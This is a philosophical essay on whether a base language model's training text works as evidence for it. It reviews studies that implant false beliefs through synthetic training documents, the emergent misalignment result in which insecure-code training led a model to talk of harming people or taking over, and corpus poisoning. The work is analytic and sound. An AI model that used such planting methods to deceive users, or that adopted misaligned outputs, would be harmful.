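If training text works as evidence, a claim that contradicts what a model has already learned should need more support than a plausible one. Slocum and colleagues tested this with 24 false claims. Some were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022, while others contradicted basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Models typically started to accept a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and further documents increased acceptance most for the most implausible claims. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted how well training would make the model accept it, with an r² of almost 0.6 on most measures. These results are roughly what we would expect if the documents were evidence. They also show that later text can override information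 from pretraining.

A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F would write the wrong temperature into code for a smart oven. Models kept most of the new claims through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out the contradictions they led to, whereas models that had only read a false claim in their instructions often gave it up. Models were less consistent about the inverse cube law. A model trained on it would use it to solve physics problems but call it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

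Refusing to give way in a debate can be reasonable, because an opponent's arguments may be weak evidence compared with thousands of documents. It is more worrying that longer reasoning made almost no difference when Slocum and colleagues gave a version of Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about its answer. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but it still chose 450°F. Models rarely changed an answer they had settled on early in their reasoning.

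A newer experiment, in Sutradhar and Roger's *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), compares false facts stated in the prompt with false facts trained into the weights. They trained an assistant, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document they put a statement of the fact it was about, so that the model would learn to accept whatever was stated in that position. They then put new false facts there. They counted an answer as a sign of belief only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, and the model trained on 10,000 facts did it 86% of the time. But when a user challenged its answers, the trained model held on to the new facts less firmly than models that had learned them through their weights.

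The original model did badly on this measure partly because its answers nearly always gave the source of a fact. Giving the source is a strength when it comes to evidence, because a reader who says "according to this note" is treating the note as testimony and can drop the claim if the note turns out to be a joke. After training on documents, a model tends to repeat their claims as its own knowledge.

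Text in the context can also have too much influence. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, including base models. Each model was given 100 statements about invented things, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates, and then asked whether various true statements were correct. Models often stopped accepting more than half of the truths they had accepted without the list. Familiar fictions, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean, generally had less effect. A statement about Norminsk is no evidence against Surat being in India, so the list seems to act more as a mere cause than as evidence. The change might be easier to justify in a base model than in an assistant, since a page that starts with a hundred made-up facts may well continue with a strange answer.

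### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied calibration using questions that can be fully answered with a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) cites this study as evidence that a pretrained model's token probabilities tend to match how often the tokens occur.

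Longer answers are harder to score because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters answer each question many times. They used another model to group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably well calibrated on all four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. Neither post-trained models nor base models that reasoned step by step before answering were reliably well calibrated.

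Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to log loss, which rewards accurate forecasts. If a model gives its top answers a probability of 70% but they are right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering that probability to 60%. Pretraining will probably make such an easy improvement if the network can predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer. It may be unable to predict this when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning that it hasn't produced yet.

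The base models' success is impressive, but calibration is a weak sign of having evidence. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can be perfectly calibrated by giving a 30% chance of rain every morning. It would be a stronger sign if a network could distinguish its own ignorance from unpredictability in what it is predicting.

Ahdritz and colleagues looked for a difference, inside a language model, between lacking knowledge and facing text that could naturally continue in many ways. Someone who can't complete "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, but nobody can be sure what comes after "Vänern is". The researchers compared two base models, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B. If the small model was unsure of the next token and the large one was confident, they took this as a sign that the small model lacked knowledge. They trained a probe to predict the large model's confidence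 from the small model's internal activity. Given one token that the large model was confident about and one that it wasn't, the probe correctly identified which was which more than 90% of the time. A probe trained on Wikipedia also worked fairly well on other kinds of text, including computer code.

They also tried a method that needs no probe. They put a possible next word in the context and repeated the prompt, expecting the suggestion to change the model's prediction more if the model lacked knowledge. This had some success in predicting when the large model would be confident. Unlike a kitchen scale, the small base model therefore seems to store some information about how much it has learned on a subject, and new information seems to affect its predictions more where it has learned less.

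### Examples as evidence about a character

Training text can also be evidence about who is speaking. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, we can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that response in that situation. Training then makes the assistant more like that character. They use this to explain emergent misalignment. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, it began to produce text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world. On this account, a programmer who secretly adds security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the code is evidence that the assistant is malicious.

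An invented calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a network gives a probability of 98% to the assistant being honest and 2% to its being malicious. An honest assistant would write insecure code in answer to an ordinary request with a probability of 0.01, and a malicious one with a probability of 0.5. After one such example, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51

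Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. Both kinds of assistant might write it with a probability of 0.9, so the example favours neither, and the probability of malice stays at 2%. Similarly, when researchers change the training prompts to ask for insecure code but keep the code the same, the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues call this method inoculation prompting.

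Inoculation prompting illustrates the difference between evidence and a mere cause. The model learns to produce the same code with or without a request for insecure code in the prompt, but the effect of training depends on what the code implies about its author. A more mechanical explanation is that, with the request in the prompt, the model already assigns the code a high probability, so the loss is low and training changes the weights less. The two explanations are compatible, because an observation that someone fully expected gives them little new evidence.

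If this is evidence, it seems to belong to the network rather than the character, since a malicious programmer doesn't find out that he is malicious by reading his own code. In a similar case, researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it also began to say that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to networks, but they write that such training should increase "the LLM's credence" that the assistant is living in the 19th century. These cases come from training assistants, though, so they only indirectly support the view that a base model's corpus is its evidence.

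### Beliefs that nothing can revise

Even if pretraining passed all four tests, the information stored in a network's weights might not be belief. Helton requires that believers be able to revise their beliefs, and no input to a finished network can change its weights. If the stored information isn't belief, it isn't evidence either on accounts that require a subject to believe its evidence.

Goldstein and Levinstein's reply, that in-context learning is a kind of revision, works only for short-lived beliefs. This fits their wider theory, because they look for representations of the world mainly in a network's activations, the temporary patterns of activity that arise as it processes a text. If a context says that a bridge has closed, the network can predict that characters will avoid it for the rest of that text, but in the next text it will predict that they cross it as before.

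A person can be in a similar position. Suppose brain damage has left a man unable to form lasting memories, but he still remembers that his village has a railway station. If you tell him it has closed, he believes you, but an hour later he has forgotten and sets off to catch a train. It would be odd to deny that he believes there is a station, even though he can revise this belief only briefly. If he does believe it, information in frozen weights might be belief too. A defender of Helton's requirement could answer that we judge the man by what a healthy memory can do, and that a base model has no healthy condition in which it would keep what it reads.

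Another reply is that developers could resume pretraining, and a few thousand documents might then change what the network stores. But the finished network has no learning mechanism of its own, so new text alone wouldn't change what it stores. A prisoner without books also gets no new evidence, but he could respond to a book as soon as someone gave him one.

### Forgotten evidence

The network also keeps only a small part of its corpus. Three trillion tokens of English take up roughly 12 terabytes. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, so it can't contain the whole corpus even in a well-compressed form. It may reproduce famous passages word for word, but most documents affect its predictions only slightly.

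Beddor describes a case of Alvin Goldman's in which Ichabod forms a belief based on excellent evidence, then over the years forgets the evidence but keeps the belief. Goldman holds that Ichabod's belief could still be justified, and uses the case against the evidentialist view that justification depends on the evidence someone has now. If Goldman is right, a network could have well-founded expectations about text even if it no longer has the documents they were based on.

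This suggests that the network's forecasts could be reasonable even if it can't cite a single source for them. But it weakens the claim that the network's evidence is everything it was trained on, since nobody would say that Ichabod still has all the evidence he has forgotten. On Williamson's view, a subject's evidence is what they know, so Ichabod may still have the belief itself as evidence if it amounts to knowledge. Similarly, a network might still have a general fact as evidence, such as that obituaries usually give the person's age, after losing every obituary it learned this from.

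Forgetting also makes it harder to correct mistakes. Suppose a network learns a novelist's birthplace from a website, and later training text reveals that the site invented its biographies. Someone who remembered where they had read the birthplace would stop relying on it, but someone who had forgotten would have no reason to connect it with the discredited site. Krasheninnikov and colleagues established how reliable each tag was before they introduced the new definitions, so their main result doesn't settle whether a network can apply what it learns about a source to claims it has already learned. If later discrediting a source weakened a base model's earlier claims from it, the model would have kept more than the claims themselves. If it didn't, the documents could still have been evidence for the network during pretraining, but the finished model would be in Ichabod's position.

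## What the evidence would say: that something was written, or that it is true

Suppose a base model has at least part of its training corpus as evidence. If evidence consists of propositions, we still have to say which ones. When a corpus contains the sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon", the model's evidence might include the proposition that the wall is visible from the Moon, or only the proposition that someone wrote that it is. Similarly, Williamson complains that philosophers who treat intuitions as evidence often don't say whether the evidence is the proposition someone intuits or the fact that they intuit it.

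### Why a corpus's claims can't all be evidence

On E=K only truths can be evidence, which excludes the claim about the Great Wall and most of what happens in novels. Contradictions cause trouble even for someone who is willing to allow false evidence. A corpus contains some claim A in one text and its denial in another. The probability of a hypothesis h on both together would be

P(h | A and not-A) = P(h and A and not-A) / P(A and not-A) = 0/0,

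which is undefined. If every claim in the corpus were evidence, that evidence would support no probabilities at all.

Under E=K, a true claim in the corpus, such as that Burundi is south of Rwanda, is part of the network's evidence only if the network knows it, and being true and in the corpus isn't enough for that. Someone who believes every line of an unreliable newspaper doesn't come to know the lines that happen to be right. A network that had absorbed the fact about Burundi the same way it absorbed the myth about the wall would be in a similar position.

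A natural fallback is to say that the evidence is always that some text occurred. Contradictory texts then don't produce contradictory evidence, because it can be true both that someone wrote that Saturn affects people's lives and that someone else denied it. Novels aren't a problem either, because a novel does contain its sentences, whether or not they are true. This view also fits the comparison with a pollster, whose evidence is what people told her.

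Evidence of this kind can still support false conclusions. Williamson gives the example of a skilfully framed suspect. The facts about where the police found fingerprints and what witnesses said are true, and they make her guilt highly probable, but she is innocent. Similarly, thousands of people have written that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and that fact could be misleading evidence that it is.

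### Kelly's objection to fallback propositions

Williamson once retreated in a similar way about perception. He suggested that the victim of the demon's illusion doesn't know that there is blood on the knife, but might still know that there appears to be. Kelly objected that she may never have formed that thought. In *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, Kelly (2025) quotes John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, who hold that perception almost always gives us beliefs about objects and rarely about how they look.

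Kelly strengthens the objection by comparing two victims of the demon. Both believe that there is a red wall ahead, and both would change their minds if the appearances changed. The only difference is that one also forms beliefs about appearances. On E=K, only that victim has evidence for the wall. Kelly finds this implausible, since their beliefs about the wall respond to the appearances equally well.

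The objection applies differently to a base model, because its training is about text in the first place, whereas for people the cautious proposition is an afterthought. But responding to a token isn't the same as representing that somebody wrote it. Williamson points out that a young child might be able to think that there is blood on a knife while lacking the concepts to think that there appears to be. Thinking "someone wrote this" also requires concepts, those of writing and of a writer. The small network trained on lists of Othello moves predicted moves well, but nothing in that experiment suggests that it represented anyone recording a game. We can imagine two networks that make identical forecasts, though only one represents its input as something people wrote. If only that one has evidence, retreating to the cautious proposition has the same awkward result as Kelly's case of the two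 victims.

Williamson's more recent answer is that the victim has good cognitive dispositions but may have no evidence for her belief. People can also have bad dispositions and still gain knowledge in lucky circumstances, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio calls "unreasonable knowledge". Williamson adds that a good cognitive system has to gather plenty of knowledge as well as avoid error. An animal that suspended judgement about everything would make no mistakes, but it would soon starve or be eaten.

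This answer does little to support the view that a base model has evidence. If it is right, a network could be an excellent predictor, and its forecasts could be reasonable in one sense, without evidence that supports them. Even calling the network's dispositions good would need an argument. For Williamson, dispositions are good when they typically lead to knowledge, or at least to beliefs that the evidence supports well, and someone would first have to show that a network's dispositions do that.

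Kelly considers Williamson's newer answer a step in the wrong direction. He compares the demon to a murderer who frames a butler by planting his fingerprints and DNA at the scene. The murderer's plan works because investigators respond rationally to evidence. Kelly thinks the demon deceives people in the same way on a larger scale, so his victims must have evidence too. Someone who slips thousands of false documents into a training corpus seems to do something similar, except that his plan requires only that training change the network's forecasts. He could also spoil a kitchen scale by calibrating it with mislabelled weights, and nobody would say he had given the scale misleading evidence. So unless the network already responds to the documents rationally, and not just predictably, Kelly's comparison doesn't support the claim that it has evidence.

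Kelly suggests two ways to avoid fallback propositions. The first is to deny that knowledge requires belief, so that someone whose beliefs are sensitive enough to how things appear can know how they appear, even without beliefs about how they appear. The second, which he prefers, is to allow evidence that isn't propositional knowledge. When he has a headache, he says, the pain itself justifies his belief that he has one. Either might let a network have its texts as evidence without representing that they occurred. But the first applies to subjects who already have beliefs about the world, and Kelly's main examples for the second are experiences. Someone who thinks the network has its texts as evidence would need a third kind of case, where an internal state that is neither belief nor experience justifies something.

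### From "she wrote it" to "it is true"

Evidence about what people wrote can support conclusions about the world, because people often write things for the reason that they are true. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a bridge closed in 1931 or in 1932. He then reads a local historian who says 1931, and who gets such dates right 90% of the time. The probability of 1931 becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

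If he later learns that she chose between the dates by tossing a coin, both 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.5, and the probability goes back to 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) calls this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater, because it removes the testimony's support for her date without supporting the other one. A town record with the date 1932 would be a rebutting defeater, because it supports the other date directly.

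The reader can respond to the coin toss only if he remembers where he got the date, as with the novelist's birthplace. But the town record could change his mind even if he had forgotten.

Most of what a base model could learn about the world would have to come through other people in this way. The encyclopedia describes someone who can't interpret weather data but can use a competent meteorologist's forecast of rain as a proxy for it. A second meteorologist who has already studied the same data might count it twice if she treated her colleague's opinion as further evidence. Similarly, a corpus may contain a measurement, the article that reported it and a hundred pages that copied the article. To draw the right conclusion about the world, a network would need some idea of which texts depend on which.

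### How much of a text's origin a model keeps

A base model clearly represents something about sources, since it continues an astrologer's column differently from a physicist's. The experiment with reliable and unreliable tags suggests that a source's track record can affect what a base model learns. But representing what astrologers tend to say is different from representing that a particular claim came from an astrologer.

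Slocum and colleagues ran a test on their fine-tuned assistant that closely resembles the historian's coin toss. They told the model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered its acceptance of the false claims only slightly. The same warning had a much larger effect when a claim appeared only in a model's instructions. So the fine-tuned model may have kept the claims but lost most of their connection to the documents. However, the warning didn't identify the false claim, and a person given such a vague warning might not know what to give up either.

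The form of a text can affect how a model reports it. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to accept false facts from its prompt. When a bare sentence stated a new fact, the model asserted it without citing the prompt 77% of the time. When a document presented the fact, the model did so only about 40% of the time, because it more often named its source. Reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that rewards chosen behaviour, made models much less likely to name the source. Afterwards, models from three families asserted between 74% and 100% of a set of false facts from public datasets, such as that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable, without mentioning where they had read them. Whether an assistant says "according to this document" therefore depends a good deal on its training.

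Fiction needs its own category, because "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific" is neither an ordinary truth nor an ordinary mistake. Dies and colleagues treated such claims as neither true nor false, along with claims drawn from imaginary medicines and from invented languages such as Dothraki and Na'vi. Familiar fictions had a smaller effect on their models, which is some sign that networks store well-known fictions differently from unfamiliar statements. Familiarity alone might explain this, so it doesn't establish that networks store these fictions *as fiction*. If a network did represent that, according to a cartoon, Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific, that proposition would be true, so it could be evidence even on E=K.

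Linguists distinguish what a speaker has seen, what she has inferred and what others have told her. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used this distinction to test whether eight post-trained models could choose words that suit the available evidence. In one story, someone has hidden a toy in a red, green or blue box. If it isn't in the red box, it *may* be in the blue one, but if it isn't in the green box either, it *has to* be. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose correctly 51 to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those with 70 or 72 billion were correct 80 to 95% of the time. In a second experiment, on verbs like "know" and "believe", the models were better at reporting facts than beliefs.

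*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tests more directly whether models distinguish a claim from a report of it. Ten post-trained models were given statements such as "I believe that X", then asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often said no when X was false. With four verbs of belief, including "think" and "suppose", they were right about false claims only 48% of the time. An instruction not to check the facts raised this to 81%. So the models could separate "the user believes X" from "X", but they tended to answer whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it.

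These results are weak evidence about how a base model handles its corpus. Most come from assistants, whose developers train them to correct mistakes, and most concern reports in the context, where the model can still read the source. The better-supported conclusion is that a base model represents what is said in different kinds of text. A finished network therefore more plausibly has "texts of this kind often claim that p" as evidence than "this text claimed that p", which would require it to remember the text.

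### When the model wrote the text

The retreat to "this text occurred" runs into a different problem once a model starts to generate. Take the earlier population of writers, 10% of them flat-earthers, but with an opening that both kinds are equally likely to use. With the same probabilities of "flat" as before (0.01 for a scientific writer and 0.9 for a flat-earther), the predictor gives "flat" a probability of

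0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099

Usually the program will pick some other word. But suppose that it happens to pick "flat" and adds it to the context. The network now processes "flat" exactly as if a person had written it, and the probability that the writer is a flat-earther becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / 0.099 ≈ 0.91

It has risen from 10% to 91% only because a program drew a random number. It is true that the word "flat" occurred, but its occurrence isn't evidence about any writer, because no writer chose the word.

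For producing plausible documents, this update is exactly right. About one document in ten should come from a flat-earther, and a document that says the Earth is flat should usually go on to defend that view. If the network ignored its own word and kept the probability at 10%, most documents that began by calling the Earth flat would continue as if a scientist had written them. The update doesn't distort the mixture of documents either. When the program picks another word, the probability of a flat-earther falls to about 1.1%, and the average over both outcomes is still

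0.099 × 0.909 + 0.901 × 0.011 ≈ 0.10

The same update is a mistake if the aim is to find out about a real person. Suppose a woman typed the opening and the network generated the next word, "flat". That word is not evidence about her, so the probability that she is a flat-earther should stay at 10%. If she then resumes typing, a network that has moved to 91% will predict her words badly.

### Observing and intervening

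Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call mistakes of this kind self-delusions. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize. An expert knows which box it is and always opens it. A model that has learned from the expert's behaviour can watch the expert open box 1 and correctly infer that the prize is there. Suppose the model instead has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is, and picks box 1 at random. It treats this choice as if the expert had made it and becomes certain that it will find the prize, although the true probability is still one half.

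The remedy is to distinguish observing an action from intervening, which means setting the action oneself without the information that would normally guide it. Causal theorists write an intervention as do(a). If θ is the location of the prize and a is the choice of box, then

P(θ | a) = 1 when a matches θ, but P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½

The expert's choice carries information about the prize because it depends on where the prize is, unlike the model's random choice. According to Ortega and colleagues, one can learn only from the effects of one's own actions, such as seeing what is inside the box after opening it.

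Ortega and colleagues also simulated a model that imitates an expert at a game with five slot-machine arms. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose the model starts with no idea which arm is best, and picks arm 3. If it treats this as the expert's choice, its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 60%. If the arm then fails to pay, the probability falls to 33%, which is still higher than before the model picked it. If the model treats the choice as its own intervention, the same loss correctly lowers the probability from 20% to about 8%. They report three sample runs in which the model treated its choices as the expert's, and in two of them it settled on a wrong arm. When it treated its choices as interventions, it explored more and came to favour the best arm.

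In a conversation, a model's own words are interventions and the user's words are observations. Ortega and colleagues argue that a language model that doesn't separate the two will treat its own earlier statements as evidence. They imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, and each time the assistant agrees that the menu has tacos, then returns to cheeseburgers when asked again. The harm is small when the user's words are informative enough to outweigh the model's, but large when the user's words are ambiguous.

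Ordinary pretraining doesn't train a network to make this distinction. Apart from machine-written text, people wrote all the training data, so the network predicts best by treating every token as an observation. A network generally can't learn the distinction from recordings of experts alone, either. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the model acts, and an expert then shows what they would have done in the same situation. A fixed corpus can't supply this because it doesn't contain the expert's response once the model departs from the recorded text.

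### Telling one's own words from other people's

Animals have a mechanism that does something similar. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then account for the movement. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves. A deer that couldn't distinguish the sound of its own steps from a wolf's would run away whenever it heard itself move. Telling the effects of one's own actions from what comes from outside therefore looks like a minimal kind of point of view, much less demanding than Rovane's commitment to rational unity.

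Being able to tell its own output from outside input isn't enough for a system to have evidence. A speakerphone subtracts the sound of its own loudspeaker from what its microphone picks up, but it has no evidence about the caller. The ability doesn't seem necessary either. A Weather Watcher can see the clouds, though it never acts and so has no actions to mistake for weather. During pretraining, a base model is more like the Watcher, because its predictions never become part of the text it learns from. The ability matters for a system that takes in its own output, as a base model does when it generates text.

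Two studies looked for self-recognition in base models, and neither found it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed a model texts and asked whether it had written them. The post-trained version told its own texts from human ones with 52 to 66% accuracy, beating chance on three of four datasets. The base version scored between 48.5% and 50.3%, no better than guessing. In a related test with pairs of texts, the base model's own texts were longer, but it treated length as a sign that someone else had written them. A base model isn't trained to answer questions about itself, so a low score might only mean that asking it was a poor way to test for self-recognition.

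*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring entropy, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities, as it read different texts. Post-trained models predicted the next token more confidently when they read their own writing than when they read another model's. For OLMo-3 32B, the researchers compared versions from successive stages of training, each reading text it had generated. The base version was essentially as confident on other models' text as on its own. The difference first appeared when developers trained the model on sample conversations, at first only in the assistant's turns. After later stages, it also appeared in other text.

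The base models did have one of the ingredients. They represented how surprising each incoming token was compared with their own forecast, and this affected how confident they were about the next one. But surprise can't separate a model's own words from a person's if the model predicts people well. When a program samples tokens from the probabilities p, their average surprise is

−Σ p(x) log p(x),

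and tokens that people write with the same probabilities have the same average surprise. In general, the better a base model matches human text, the less its own text will differ from it. The network doesn't keep a separate record of which tokens the program sampled, either. If a person types the same words that the program would have picked, the network's internal activity is the same. Any recognition has to come from the words.

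Post-trained models can manage this partly because they decide more in advance. When asked 50 times to do something like "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B concentrated on fewer foods than the base version did. When the researchers started its answer with a food it hadn't been about to choose, such as haggis, its later forecasts became less confident, and it could often report that someone else had written the start. Replacing the stored internal activity for the request with activity from a request about haggis could reverse that report. The model seems to have compared the words with something like an intention, much as the sensory system compares a movement with a command. Starting the base model's answer with a particular food made its forecasts more confident, as we would expect if the new words only narrowed down what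 kind of text it was.

These models are well behind the current best, and in post-trained models the effect on entropy grew with size, so a larger base model might behave differently. On current results, the case that a base model has evidence is stronger for text that people wrote than for text the model generated. Even the corpus is not entirely reliable, because web pages now include a lot of text written by language models. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output goes back into its training data, further training will only confirm its biases. Such a page is evidence that the text occurred, but a network that treated it as an independent human report would be learning from its own guesses.
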